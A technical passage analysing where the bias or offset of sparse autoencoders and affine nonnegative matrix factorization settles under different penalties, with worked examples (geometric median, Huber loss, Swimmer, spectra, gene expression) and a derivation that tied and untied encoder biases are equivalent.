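which is the matrix from the 2024 paper. Consider two sources distributed uniformly over one of three shapes, each centered on zero and reaching from −1 to 1 along both axes. The covariance between the sources is zero for all three, so F is the identity matrix and the ellipse is the circle of radius 1. The table gives the mean of z² as variance plus squared constant, for latents with gain 1.

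| Shape | Latents along the axes | Latents at 45° | Optimal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1/3 + 1 = 1.33 | 1/3 + 2 = 2.33 | Separates the sources |
| Disc | 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 | 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 | Not unique |
| Diamond | 1/6 + 1 = 1.17 | 1/6 + 1/2 = 0.67 | Mixes the sources |

The square contains the circle and touches it only on the axes, so the autoencoder recovers the sources. The disc's edge coincides with the circle, so every rotation is equally good. The diamond, a smaller square turned by 45 degrees, lies inside the circle, and the optimal latents line up with its sides and so mix the two sources. The sources are uncorrelated in all three cases, so a method that used only correlations could not distinguish the shapes.

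A few extreme points can determine the result, as they can for the offset in an exact fit. If we add the four corner points (±1, ±1) to a million points on the disc, the hull becomes the full square and the autoencoder recovers the sources.

### Directions that are close together

When the columns of A are not orthogonal, the weight penalty also favors codes in which sources with similar directions have similar encodings. Dorrell and colleagues show examples where this causes sources to mix and others where it causes them to separate.

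To see how large the effect is, take the square again, with two dictionary columns of length one whose dot product is ρ ≥ 0. Working out F gives diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of

f = ρ [4/3 + 2λ/(1 − ρ²)].

For the square, the autoencoder recovers the sources if f is below 1. This requires the directions to be more than about 41 degrees apart (ρ < 0.75) when λ is close to zero, and more than about 73 degrees apart when λ = 1. The autoencoder can therefore mix even ideal sources if their directions are too similar.

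The formula for F contains the inverse of AᵀA, which exists only if the columns of A are linearly independent. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a typical sparse autoencoder, whose dictionary has more columns than the activation has dimensions.

Requiring exact reconstruction is a less serious restriction, because Dorrell and colleagues prove a similar theorem for autoencoders that trade reconstruction error against the penalties, although D then has to be found numerically. In one of their examples, latents that are separate under weak penalties become mixed when the penalties are strengthened on the same data.

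### Encoders that clip

The encoder in the theorem computes each latent as a linear function of the data plus a constant. Its outputs are nonnegative on every data point, so a ReLU would leave them unchanged. In a sparse autoencoder, most of the values entering the ReLU are negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero.

Whittington and colleagues had to correct a theorem because of this difference. Their published result for mixed data did not state that the code must be linear in the sources. The correction includes a nonlinear code that mixes the sources and still reconstructs the data exactly, with decoder weights of the same size as the best linear code's and half its activity penalty.

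Clipping also changes the offset. Without clipping, one latent can represent a variable uniform between −1 and 1 with b = −1, the lower end of the range, and the mean of z² is 4/3. With clipping, one latent can represent the positive values and another the negative values, with b = 0, the middle of the range, and a total mean square of 1/3. The decoder needs two weights instead of one, but after rescaling to balance activity against decoder weights, the total penalty is still 29 percent lower.

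*Convex Efficient Coding* studies this split as a model of the retina, where some neurons respond to increases in a signal and others to decreases. For a variable I that is never negative, Dorrell and colleagues show that a single channel is optimal if

Prob(I = 0) > (mean of I)² / (mean of I²).

The offset then stays at I = 0. If the variable can only be 0 or 1, the condition is that it is 1 less than half the time. So for an encoder that can clip, the offset depends on how often a variable is exactly zero, not only on its range.

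The result also depends on penalizing squared activity. Dorrell and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that a mixed code can have the same L1 penalty as a separate one, even when the sources fill a complete rectangle.

### Which end of a source becomes zero

Within the theorem's setting, the activity penalty also selects between a latent and its reflection. Both have the same variance and the same size of weights, so only the constants differ. The one with the lower penalty is zero when the source is at whichever extreme is closer to its mean.

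The points 2, 3 and 5 have mean 3.33, which is closer to the low end, 2, than to the high end, 5. The mean of z² is therefore lower with b = 2 (3.33) than with b = 5 (4.33). For a latent that is 1 on a fraction p of the data and 0 on the rest, the mean of z² is p, and for its reflection it is 1 − p. If 10 percent of the texts are French, the mean of z² is 0.1 for a "French" latent and 0.9 for a "not French" latent. If 90 percent are French, the "not French" latent has the lower mean.

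This choice also depends on extreme points. Adding a fourth point at −2 to the other three moves the mean to 2. The high end is now 3 away from the mean and the low end is 4 away, so the offset moves from 2 to 5 and the latent reverses direction. The point that had a code of 0 now has a code of 3, although none of the original three points has changed.

Once the cost has selected an end of each source's range, the fitted offset b is the point where every source is at its selected end. This point may differ from the offset that generated the data. If a source ranges from 2 to 5 and its lower end is selected, the recovered latent ranges from 0 to 3 (up to scale), and b includes the other 2 units along the source's direction. The theorem's definition of recovery allows this shift.

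When the two ends of a source are equally far from its mean, the cost doesn't determine even this conventional zero point. For a source s with mean 0 that ranges from −1 to 1, the latent s + 1 with b = −1 has the same cost as the latent 1 − s with b = 1. If there is a spare latent, we can also use both, as (s + 1)/√2 and (1 − s)/√2, with decoder weights 1/√2 and −1/√2. This reconstructs s exactly with b = 0, and the activity and weight costs are unchanged. Unequal gains whose squares still add up to 1 can put b anywhere between −1 and 1. In the square example, with enough spare latents, the offset can therefore be any point in the square, even though the autoencoder recovers both directions.

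## Where a sparsity penalty places the offset

Sparse autoencoders usually pay for the plain sum of their latents, not the sum of squares, and this changes where the best offset lies. Dorrell works out where it goes when each data point can take whichever nonnegative code suits it best. The objective is to minimize

mean of ‖x − (Wz + b)‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁

over the dictionary, the codes and the offset, with z ≥ 0 and every dictionary column at length one. The 2 only simplifies later formulas, and it makes this λ half the λ in the standard form given earlier. The offset is free and carries no penalty. In a common variant, the columns can have any length and the penalty multiplies each latent by the length of its column. Dorrell shows that the two versions have the same optimal solutions up to rescaling, so the choice between them doesn't affect b.

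### The offset as an average remainder

The penalty doesn't contain b, so for any given dictionary and codes the best offset is the same as without a penalty, the average of the remainders x − Wz:

b = x̄ − Wz̄.

This relation therefore holds at every optimum of the penalized problem, local or global, with any number of latents. The penalty affects b only through the mean code z̄. If a latent never reaches zero, lowering it by the same small amount on every input reduces the penalty, and b can adjust to keep the reconstruction unchanged. An optimal code has no such latents, which rules out upward shifts. But b still generally differs from the data mean. For example, if the only active latent has strength 2 on a tenth of the data and is zero elsewhere, b lies 0.2 below the mean along that latent's direction.

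The relation doesn't determine b by itself, because the best codes also depend on b. To get an explicit answer, Dorrell removes the limit on the number of latents.

### One latent for each ray

Suppose a data point activates one latent with direction (1, 0) at strength 3 and another with direction (0, 1) at strength 4. Together they contribute (3, 4), with a total activity of 7. A single latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) contributes the same vector with an activity of 5. By the triangle inequality, replacing two active latents that point in different directions with one that contributes the same vector always reduces total activity. If there are enough latents, an optimal code therefore uses only one direction for each data point.

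The best direction runs straight from b to x. If r = ‖x − b‖ is the distance between them, a latent with activation a costs

(r − a)² + 2λa,

which is smallest at a = max(r − λ, 0). The reconstruction stops short of the data point by λ. A point within λ of b gets the all-zero code, since activating a latent would cost more than it saves. Data points on the same ray from b can share a latent, so the smallest sufficient dictionary has one latent for each ray that contains a point further than λ from b.

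Substituting the best a gives a cost that depends only on distance:

- r², if r ≤ λ
- 2λr − λ², if r > λ.

These costs no longer involve the dictionary or the codes, and the optimal b is the point that minimizes their sum over the data.

Statisticians know this cost as Huber's loss, which they use to limit the influence of outliers. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) proves that giving every observation its own shift, with an L1 penalty on the shifts, leads to the same fit as Huber's method. *Robust Data Fusion via Subsampling* (2025) gives the same equivalence with the penalty scaled as it is here. In an autoencoder with unlimited latents, b is likewise the fitted center and each code is a penalized shift away from it.

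Each data point pulls b toward itself with a force equal to its distance from b, capped at λ, and at the minimum these pulls balance. If every point lies within λ of the data mean, the cap has no effect, so b is the mean and all the codes are zero. As λ approaches zero, every point away from b pulls equally hard, and b approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to the data.

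The points 2, 3 and 5 show both limits:

| λ | Offset b | Code of 2 | Code of 3 | Code of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The point at 2 has a latent that points down, and the point at 5 has one that points up. The codes in the first row add up to 3, whereas the lowest total with a single latent was 4, at b = 2.

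*The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth* (Vardi and Zhang, 2000) gives a test for whether a data point is the geometric median. We add up the unit vectors from that point toward all the others. The point is the median exactly when the length of the sum is at most the number of data points at that location. For the four points in the plane, A = (1, 1), B = (4, 1), C = (1, 3) and D = (2, 2), the sum at D has length 0.69, which is less than 1, so for small λ the offset is at D. Three latents then point from D toward A, B and C, with a total activity of 5.06, compared with 7 in the original description, which had offset (1, 1) and one latent per axis. D, the only point where both of the original latents were active, is now the only point with an all-zero code.

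Vardi and Zhang note that the geometric median is unique unless all the points lie on one line. So although an exact fit with three latents allowed any offset in the plane, a small L1 penalty with enough latents allows only one. This offset is much less sensitive to extreme points than offsets based on minimum values or ranges. If we move B from (4, 1) to (40, 1), the resultant at D shrinks to 0.42 and the offset does not change, while the data mean moves from (2, 1.75) to (11, 1.75).

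As a check, Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross. Only four latents became active, one for each arm, and the geometric median was at the crossing.

### Data on a line

When the data lie on a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. There are only two directions away from b, so two latents are enough. If at least half the data are at the lowest value, or at least half are at the highest, the median is at that value and one latent is enough. Otherwise the optimum has two opposed latents, one for each side of b. Dorrell explains the opposed pairs of latents in trained sparse autoencoders as an instance of this result.

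The one-half comes from balancing the pulls on b when λ is small. Suppose a fraction q of the data sits at the lowest value and b is slightly above it. These points pull b down with a combined force of q times their distance from b. The other points are all more than λ away and pull b up with a combined force of (1 − q)λ. The forces balance when b is λ(1 − q)/q above the lowest value. If q is at least one half, this distance is at most λ, and the lowest points need no latent. If q is smaller, the distance would exceed λ, and a second latent would lower the objective.

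Suppose a feature is present in 70 percent of the data, with value 1 when present and 0 when absent. For small λ, the offset represents the feature as present, and a latent with direction −1 marks its absence. This latent's average activity is 0.3, compared with 0.7 for a latent that marks presence. Setting b to the mean, 0.7, would require two latents with a total average activity of 0.42. For a single binary feature, the sparsity penalty and the squared activity penalty both make a latent mark the rarer state.

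### Sparsity without a charge for activity

These results depend on the L1 penalty. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that a TopK autoencoder that allows at least two active latents can fit data on a line through the origin in infinitely many ways, provided the space has at least three dimensions. One such fit uses two unit directions that tilt away from the line by the same angle θ on opposite sides, plus a second pair pointing the opposite way. Activating either pair equally cancels the sideways parts and can reproduce any point on that pair's side of the origin exactly. At θ = 60 degrees, the total activity is twice what an opposed pair along the line would need. An L1 penalty would rule this solution out, but TopK limits only the number of active latents.

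The ray argument also applies to the offset. With unlimited latents, a single latent can reach any data point exactly from any b, so every offset gives the same loss in TopK training. With a penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU autoencoders, the loss does depend on the offset when data points repeat. If the penalty is μ per active latent, a point at distance r from b adds r² or μ to the loss, whichever is smaller. For small μ, the best offset is therefore the most common data point, or any data point if none repeat.

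*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) starts the pre-encoder bias b of its TopK models at the geometric median, which is therefore a little odd. It may still be a good starting point, but nothing in the TopK objective keeps b there.

### Comparing the offset with the true zero

Suppose features with known directions generated the data. We call the point where none of these features is present the true zero. Ideally, the L1 penalty would place the offset there. Dorrell doesn't directly test whether it does, but we can apply Vardi and Zhang's test to artificial data. The calculations below are not from either paper.

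If two independent binary features have perpendicular unit directions and are each present with probability p, the data lie at the four corners of a square. The true zero is the corner (0, 0), which holds a fraction (1 − p)² of the data. The resultant from that corner, which is the sum of the unit vectors toward the other three corners weighted by their fractions of the data, has length √2 p(1 − p) + p².

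At p = 0.3, the resultant is 0.39 and 0.49 of the data is at the true zero, so for small λ the offset is at the true zero. At p = 0.4, the resultant is 0.50 and only 0.36 of the data is at the true zero, so the offset moves to (0.27, 0.27). The offset leaves the true zero at p = 0.34, compared with p = 0.5 for a single feature.

The reason is visible in the average activity of different descriptions at p = 0.4:

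| Offset | Latents | Average activity |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | One for each feature | 0.80 |
| (0, 0) | One for each feature, one for both together | 0.71 |
| (0.27, 0.27) | One for each corner | 0.68 |
| (0.40, 0.40), the data mean | One for each corner | 0.69 |

Most of the reduction in the penalty comes from giving the combination of both features its own latent. Moving the offset reduces the penalty by only about 4 percent more, and setting the offset to the mean is almost as good as setting it to the optimum. The penalty therefore determines the offset b only weakly. A correct offset also doesn't guarantee that the latents match the features. At p = 0.3 the offset is correct, but the combination still has its own latent, so each feature's latent is off when both features are present.

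The result would be different if the dictionary had no extra latents, only the two true directions and their opposites. The activity for each data point would then be its distance from b along one axis plus its distance along the other, so the best b would be the median of the data in each coordinate. For any number of perpendicular features, this median stays at the true zero as long as each feature is present less than half the time.

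The angle between the two features matters less. The offset moves away from the true zero at p = 0.31 instead of 0.34 if their directions are 60 degrees apart, and at p = 0.38 if they are 120 degrees apart.

### Why more features make it worse

With k independent features, the true zero holds a fraction (1 − p)^k of the data, which shrinks quickly as k grows. The pulls away from it don't cancel, because the features can only add to the true zero and so all the other data points lie on the same side of it. For perpendicular features, the resultant has length

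(mean of √n) / √k,

where n is the number of features present on a data point. Comparing this with (1 − p)^k gives the highest frequency at which the offset stays at the true zero:

| Features | Highest frequency of each | Average number present | Share of data at the true zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 34% | 0.7 | 43% |
| 10 | 12% | 1.2 | 28% |
| 100 | 2% | 2.0 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0 | 5% |

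Even with a million features, the average number present could be only about six. He et al. aim for 80 or 160 active latents at a time in their autoencoders. If each activation contained a similar number of independent features, almost no activation would be near the true zero, and the geometric median would also be far from it.

The geometric median would be close to the data mean. With 100 features that are each present 10 percent of the time, the mean has a coordinate of 0.1 along every feature and the geometric median has about 0.096. The two are close because nearly all the data points are about equally far from the center, at distances that average about 3 with a standard deviation of only 0.4. When distances vary this little, minimizing their sum is almost the same as minimizing the sum of their squares, which gives the mean.

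Schwank and Drton (2025), in *On the distance between mean and geometric median in high dimensions*, prove that if each coordinate depends on only a fixed number of neighboring coordinates, the distance between the geometric median and the mean shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of dimensions. Their theorem assumes that each coordinate has a bounded density, so it doesn't strictly cover binary features, but their formula for the remaining gap also gives 0.096 here.

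The geometric median and the mean often agree in real activations too. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they are close on 15 of 19 models. On the other four, a small fraction of activations with extreme lengths distorts the mean. The agreement alone doesn't show that the activations consist of many independent features, since any roughly symmetric distribution would also produce it.

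### How far trained autoencoders are from this optimum

The ray solution may need as many latents as there are data points. Dorrell gives a test for whether a smaller dictionary has reached the same optimum. If a local optimum leaves every data point within λ of its reconstruction, no additional latent can improve it. If some point is further than λ from its reconstruction, adding a latent along its residual would reduce the error by more than it increases the activity penalty.

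Judging by figures that Dorrell reports, one real autoencoder seems far from passing this test. It has 24,576 latents and reconstructs activations from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Its training penalty corresponds to a λ of about 3 percent of an activation's distance from the data mean. Its reconstruction error is 14 percent of the variance, so a typical residual is about 37 percent of that distance, or roughly twelve times λ. The unlimited-width result therefore can't predict this autoencoder's decoder bias. With far fewer latents than data points, many points have to share latents, and the example with only the true directions shows how much this can change the best offset.

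A trained encoder restricts the codes further. For data on a line, a ReLU encoder can produce the optimal codes exactly. In more dimensions, a ReLU latent is active on everything to one side of a boundary, so it can't respond to only one data point when others surround it, which the ray solution may require. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limitation for data made from binary features plus noise. If a feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, no encoder that computes each latent from a single weighted sum of the inputs can give the exact probability that the feature is present. This result applies to ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not to TopK, where each latent also depends on the other latents' weighted sums.

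The relation b = x̄ − Wz̄ still holds with an encoder if b appears only in the decoder, because changing b then changes only the reconstruction. If the autoencoder also subtracts b from the activation before encoding it, changing b also changes the codes, and the relation need not hold.

Training may also stop at a local optimum that isn't global. Dorrell proves that every local optimum is global when there are at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N data points. For a million data points, that is about 500 billion latents.

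## Tests of affine NMF on data with a known offset

Laurberg and Hansen tested affine NMF in the 2007 conference paper that introduced it. They added a constant background to nonnegative data and checked whether the fit recovered it. We can't check a sparse autoencoder's fitted decoder bias in the same way, because nobody knows where the true zero of a network's activations is.

### The model and its updates

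Laurberg and Hansen write the model as V ≈ WH + W₀1ᵀ, which is X ≈ WZ + b1ᵀ in the notation used here. All entries of W, Z and b are nonnegative. They minimize

½‖X − WZ − b1ᵀ‖² + λ × (sum of all latents over all data points),

with every dictionary column scaled to length one. The offset has no length constraint and carries no penalty.

They fit the model with multiplicative updates, the usual method for NMF. Let R = WZ + b1ᵀ be the current reconstruction, with columns r_n. With ⊗ and the divisions applied entry by entry, the updates are

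Z ← Z ⊗ (WᵀX) / (WᵀR + λ)

w_j ← w_j ⊗ Σ_n z_jn [x_n + (r_nᵀw_j) w_j] / Σ_n z_jn [r_n + (x_nᵀw_j) w_j]

b ← b ⊗ (X1) / (R1).

Every factor is nonnegative, so nothing can change sign. In the update for Z, the ratio is above 1 exactly where raising the latent would lower the cost. The extra terms in the update for w_j account for the fixed column length. The offset follows the ordinary NMF rule for a dictionary column whose latent is always 1. (The published formula for b has column sums where row sums are needed, since b has one entry per row of X.)

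Take the four points A = (1, 1), B = (4, 1), C = (1, 3) and D = (2, 2) again, with the correct directions and codes but an offset that is too low, b = (0.5, 0.5). The first coordinates of the data add up to 8 and those of the reconstruction to 6. The second coordinates add up to 7 and 5. One update gives

b = (0.5 × 8/6, 0.5 × 7/5) = (0.67, 0.70).

If we hold the codes fixed, the next update gives b = (0.80, 0.84), and further updates bring b closer to (1, 1). A positive entry of b stops changing only when the two sums are equal, which is the relation b = x̄ − Wz̄ from the previous section.

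The same shortfall also affects the codes, however. With λ = 0.1 and the original b, the update multiplies the first latent of D by 2/(1.5 + 0.1) = 1.25, although it already had the correct value. Part of a missing offset can therefore end up in the latents, and the penalty then has to remove it. Suppose b has reached (1, 1) but the first latent of A is still 0.5 when it should be zero. Without a penalty, repeated updates reduce it to 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, and after 100 updates it is still about 0.01. With λ = 0.1, it is below 0.00001 by then.

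### Four datasets

Laurberg and Hansen compared affine NMF with standard NMF and with sparse NMF, which has the same penalty but no offset. They gave standard and sparse NMF one extra dictionary column so that all three methods could produce reconstructions of the same maximum rank. The extra column can also represent the offset if its latent is constant.

The simplest dataset has 2,000 points in two dimensions, made from two directions, exponentially distributed codes and an offset. Standard and sparse NMF each fitted three columns, two of which pointed almost exactly toward the true offset, while the third was a mixture of the offset and one of the true directions. Affine NMF found directions and an offset close to the true ones.

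This is a favorable case, because an exponential distribution puts many values near zero and so gives the data a visible corner at b. The penalty should still move the offset slightly into the data, because raising b lowers the penalty at rate λ for nearly every point and reduces accuracy only for points near the edge. If the directions are perpendicular and correct and the codes average 1, the offset that minimizes the objective at λ = 0.01 is about 0.13 too high along each direction. Laurberg and Hansen don't give the λ they used.

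They then simulated data in 100 dimensions with ten latents. They drew the entries of the dictionary and the offset uniformly at random, drew exponential codes, and rescaled each code to sum to 1. Laurberg's doctoral thesis, *Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2008), which reprints the paper, shows results for 20 to 200 data points. This test also included standard and sparse NMF applied after subtracting each row's minimum. The error measure compares the contributions of the offset and of each latent with the true contributions, not just the total reconstructions. By this measure, standard and sparse NMF failed to find the true factors, subtracting the minimum helped, and affine NMF did best. Laurberg and Hansen point out that the methods with an explicit offset had an advantage because they use the fact that the offset is the same for every data point.

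The other two datasets are images. One is Swimmer, a set of 256 stick figures from Donoho and Stodden. Affine NMF recovered the torso and all 16 limb positions separately, while standard and sparse NMF put some of the torso in every dictionary column. Donoho and Stodden had used 16 columns, which left none for the torso. According to Laurberg's thesis, later users chose 17, hoping to get the torso as a separate part, but many algorithms still failed. The other methods that succeeded look for non-overlapping parts.

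The last dataset has 197 business-card portraits of university staff, each 30 by 40 pixels, to which Laurberg and Hansen added the same university watermark. They fitted 25 dictionary images. With sparse NMF, the watermark was visible in about half of them. With affine NMF, it appeared only in the offset, and most of the dictionary images showed a single part of the picture. Standard NMF gave very noisy images. This is the only test on photographs, and the watermark is the only part of the correct answer that is known. The photographer had centered and scaled the portraits, so they probably share other features that belong in the offset. Whether a dictionary image shows a single part is judged by eye.

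### Is the affine model more unique?

Laurberg and Hansen write that the affine model has "improved uniqueness properties". They offer these tests as evidence but do not prove a theorem. The rest of this analysis, including the calculations for Swimmer and the 100-dimensional data, is not in their paper.

Whether affine NMF has more or fewer exact fits than ordinary NMF depends on how many latents the ordinary model has. An offset is an extra latent held constant, so an affine NMF with k latents can't have more exact fits than an ordinary NMF with k + 1. But it has at least as many as an ordinary NMF with k latents, because it includes every such model as the case b = 0.

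NMF can fit all three synthetic datasets exactly without an offset. Two columns, one along each axis, are enough for any nonnegative data in two dimensions. In the other two datasets, the dictionary columns can include the offset. The columns can be w_j + b in the 100-dimensional test, and one limb's columns can include the torso in Swimmer.

The data matrices have ranks 2, 10 and 13, so the competing methods did not need an extra column to reach the necessary rank either. The results depend on which exact fit each method finds, and in affine NMF that depends on the nonnegativity constraints and the penalty.

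### Why the penalty finds the torso

In Swimmer, nonnegativity alone confines the offset b to the torso. The latents can only add brightness, so in an exact fit the offset at each pixel can't exceed that pixel's lowest value across the images. Every pixel outside the torso is dark in some image, so the offset there must be 0. At the torso pixels, it can be anything between 0 and 1.

It also forces the 16 latents to be the 16 limb positions. Each position occurs in 64 images, but any two positions of different limbs occur together in only 16. Covering a position without a dedicated latent would take at least four latents that each light two limbs, and each of those could help cover only two positions. Latents that light three or four limbs cover even fewer images. An exact fit without a dedicated latent for every position would therefore need more than 16 latents.

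What remains open is how to divide the torso. The four latents of a limb must all contain the same share of it, because one of them is always on and the total must not change. The offset takes whatever the limbs leave. Each limb has 6 pixels and the torso has 12, so with pixels of brightness 1 and columns of length one, the total activity per image is:

| Where the torso goes | Total activity |
|---|---|
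| In the offset | 4√6 = 9.80 |
| Shared equally among the four limbs | 4√6.75 = 10.39 |
| In the latents of one limb | 3√6 + √18 = 11.59 |
| In a latent of its own | 4√6 + √12 = 13.26 |

If a limb column includes any share of the torso, the corresponding latent's activity increases, so for small λ the best fit puts the whole torso in the offset. With a larger λ, the offset also contains faint traces of the limbs, because the penalty shrinks the codes and the offset makes up for part of the lost brightness. At λ = 0.1, these traces have a brightness of about 0.014.

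The table also shows why sparse NMF did so badly. Without an unpenalized offset, only the last three rows are available. The extra column lets sparse NMF represent the correct answer, but that answer has the highest penalty of the three. The solution with the lowest penalty spreads the torso over all the limbs, which is the result Laurberg and Hansen observed. A better control would have left the extra column unpenalized without requiring its latent to be constant, which would show how much of the improvement comes from removing the penalty and how much from holding the latent constant.

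### Why it finds too much in the 100-dimensional data

In each row of the dictionary, we can subtract the smallest of the ten entries from all ten and add it to the offset. This doesn't change the fit, because the codes sum to 1, but it shortens all the columns and so reduces the penalty.

The smallest of ten entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 1/11 on average. Among exact fits that keep the true codes, up to scale, the penalty is therefore lowest when the offset's entries average 0.59 instead of the true 0.50. This offset reduces the typical length of a column from 5.8 to 5.0 and the penalty by about 13 percent. Fits with different codes may have an even lower penalty.

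This mistake would add little to Laurberg and Hansen's measure of error. Moving the smallest entries into the offset gives an error of about 0.045, whereas the exact fit with columns w_j + b and no offset gives about 1. So affine NMF can have a much lower error than the other methods here and still overestimate the offset in every row.

Swimmer avoids this problem because every pixel is dark in at least one of the columns for each limb, so there is nothing to move. Laurberg and colleagues prove that an NMF can be unique only if both its dictionary and its codes contain zeros. The uniform dictionary has none, so the part of the simulated data that comes from the latents has other nonnegative factorizations even when the correct offset is known.

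### Removing the baseline first

Subtracting each row's minimum is the simplest alternative, but it can fail even without noise. Suppose a background glow of 1 is added to every pixel of the four three-pixel images from the beginning, (2, 2, 0), (0, 3, 3), (1, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 1). The row minima are then 1, 3 and 1. Subtracting them removes 2 too much from the middle pixel, because at least one part lights that pixel in every image. The two true parts can then no longer fit the result exactly.

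Affine NMF with two latents and a small penalty recovers the glow in this example. An exact fit with an offset above (1, 1, 1) needs a third latent, and any lower offset requires more activity.

In the 100-dimensional simulation, subtracting the minimum also removes too much from every row. The minimum would equal the offset plus the smallest dictionary entry only if some data point used the corresponding latent alone, but a single latent accounts for more than half of the code in only about 2 percent of the data points. The subtracted offset is therefore too high by roughly 0.35 with 20 data points and 0.28 with 200. On Laurberg and Hansen's scale, this contributes an error of about a third and a quarter, respectively, excluding any errors in the latents.

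Noise, by contrast, makes the minimum too low. Suppose a pixel has a constant true brightness of 1 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of 200 measurements is about 0.73 on average, and the lowest of 2,000 is about 0.66, so more data make the estimate worse. If no part covers the pixel, the affine fit uses the average of the measurements, which has a typical error of 0.007 with 200 measurements.

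*Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (Gillis, 2012) presents a method that subtracts from each data point a nonnegative combination of the other data points, rather than removing one vector from all the data. It subtracts as much as possible without creating negative entries. For example, subtracting half of (3, 4, 2) from the brightened image (3, 3, 1) leaves (1.5, 1, 0). Factorizing the new matrix and then undoing the subtraction gives a factorization of the original data.

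The subtraction creates zeros, and zeros restrict the possible factorizations. Gillis proves that the method gives optimal and sparse solutions when the data are separable, in the sense of Donoho and Stodden, and leaves only a finite number of exact factorizations when the matrix has rank three. But it removes a different vector from each image instead of estimating an offset, and the example still contains some of the glow. It is also sensitive to small amounts of noise. If noise turns one pixel of an image black, no image in which that pixel is lit can be subtracted from it.

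### Negative values that are only noise

In some data, the true zero is known and only the measurements fall below it. In astronomical spectra, for example, the light from a source can't be negative, but a faint measurement can be after the sky background is subtracted. The difficulty with such data is keeping the known zero in place.

Some NMF software sets negative values in the data to zero. Green and Bailey (2023), in *Algorithms for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization on Noisy Data With Negative Values*, tested this clipping on 500 simulated noisy spectra, each with two peaks and no signal elsewhere. The fitted dictionary had a positive baseline outside the peaks because clipping removes the negative noise and keeps the positive noise. For Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, clipping raises the average to 0.4σ.

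Their remedy, Shift-NMF, adds a constant y to the data that is large enough to make every entry nonnegative, and adds the same constant to the reconstruction. The objective is

‖(X + y) − (WZ + y)‖²,

with a weight on each entry to reflect how noisy it is. The two constants cancel, so the best fit is the same as without the shift. Its only purpose is to keep the multiplicative updates nonnegative:

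Z ← Z ⊗ Wᵀ(X + y) / Wᵀ(WZ + y).

This is the affine update for Z without the penalty, with the offset fixed at y. If one shifted only the data, the dictionary of an ordinary NMF would also have to represent the constant, and fitting b would mean estimating a number that the user had already chosen.

A large shift slows the fit. If an entry of the data is 2 and its reconstruction is 1.5, the update factor is 1.33 when the shift y is 0 but only 1.04 when y is 10. Green and Bailey ran Shift-NMF with two and five times the smallest sufficient shift, and both runs took longer to reach a comparable error. Their second algorithm, Nearly-NMF, avoids most of the delay by using only as much shift as each update requires.

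They tested Nearly-NMF on simulated quasar spectra. In the 130,000 training spectra, 61 percent of the entries were missing and 11 percent of the rest were negative. They fitted five dictionary columns to these data and another five to the noise-free spectra, then used each set to fit 70,000 new noisy spectra. The median difference in weighted squared error between the two sets was 0.54, on a typical total of about 4,440. So noise around a known zero requires an algorithm that treats negative and positive deviations the same way, not a learned offset.

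### Offsets in gene expression

NMF with an offset has also been applied to data other than images. *Extracting Gene Expression Profiles Common to Colon and Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* (Badea, 2008) uses it to study tumors. Each data point is a tissue sample, each of its entries measures the activity of one gene, and the latents stand for groups of genes that are active together. Many genes are active at the same level in every sample, and the offset is meant to absorb this constant activity. Badea took logarithms of the measurements first, so a constant offset corresponds to a constant factor in the original units.

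In a synthetic test with 20 samples and four groups, 50 of the genes were constant. Standard NMF reconstructed the constant genes from combinations of the groups. Adding an offset removed them from all the groups and grouped the samples much more accurately.

Badea's objective has no sparsity penalty, so something else must have kept the constant genes out of the groups. In an exact fit, a constant gene can be part of the dictionary only if some nonnegative weighted sum of the latents is the same for every sample. A single sample with all latents at zero would rule this out. Swimmer has such a constant sum for each limb. When the samples have no constant sum, nonnegativity and the fit are enough to put constant genes entirely in the offset. For genes that vary between samples, the contribution of a latent that never reaches zero can still include part of the offset.

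Badea then fitted two real datasets together, with shared gene groups but a separate offset for each dataset. One had 76 samples from pancreatic cancer patients, half of them tumors, and the other had 182 colon tumors and 22 controls. When the model used five groups, one of them separated the pancreatic tumors from the controls fairly well, although the algorithm had no labels. The same group was active in 91 of the colon tumors. Separate offsets make sense here because a gene's usual level can differ between the two tissues, and with a single offset the gene groups would have had to account for that difference. Badea doesn't report a fit of the real data without offsets, so the direct evidence that they helped comes from the synthetic test.

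## How published sparse autoencoders set their biases

The decoder of a sparse autoencoder adds b to every reconstruction. In many published autoencoders, the encoder also subtracts b from each activation first, so that one vector is both the decoder bias and the pre-encoder bias. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this design on a one-layer language model, and several later groups copied it. If σ stands for ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK, this *tied* form is

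z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc), with reconstruction Wz + b.

It amounts to subtracting b from all the data, running an autoencoder without an offset, and adding b back at the end. The *untied* form skips the subtraction:

z = σ(W_enc x + b′_enc), with reconstruction Wz + b.

### Why the two forms are equivalent

Multiplying out the encoder's input in the tied form gives

W_enc(x − b) + b_enc = W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b).

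A tied autoencoder is an untied one with b′_enc = b_enc − W_enc b, and any untied autoencoder becomes a tied one if we set b_enc = b′_enc + W_enc b. For every x, both forms pass the same values to σ, so the codes, the reconstructions and any penalty on the codes are the same.

With b = 3, a single latent with encoder weight 1, and b_enc = −1, the tied encoder computes ReLU(x − 3 − 1), which maps the points 2, 3 and 5 to the codes 0, 0 and 1. The untied encoder with b′_enc = −4 computes the same function, ReLU(x − 4).

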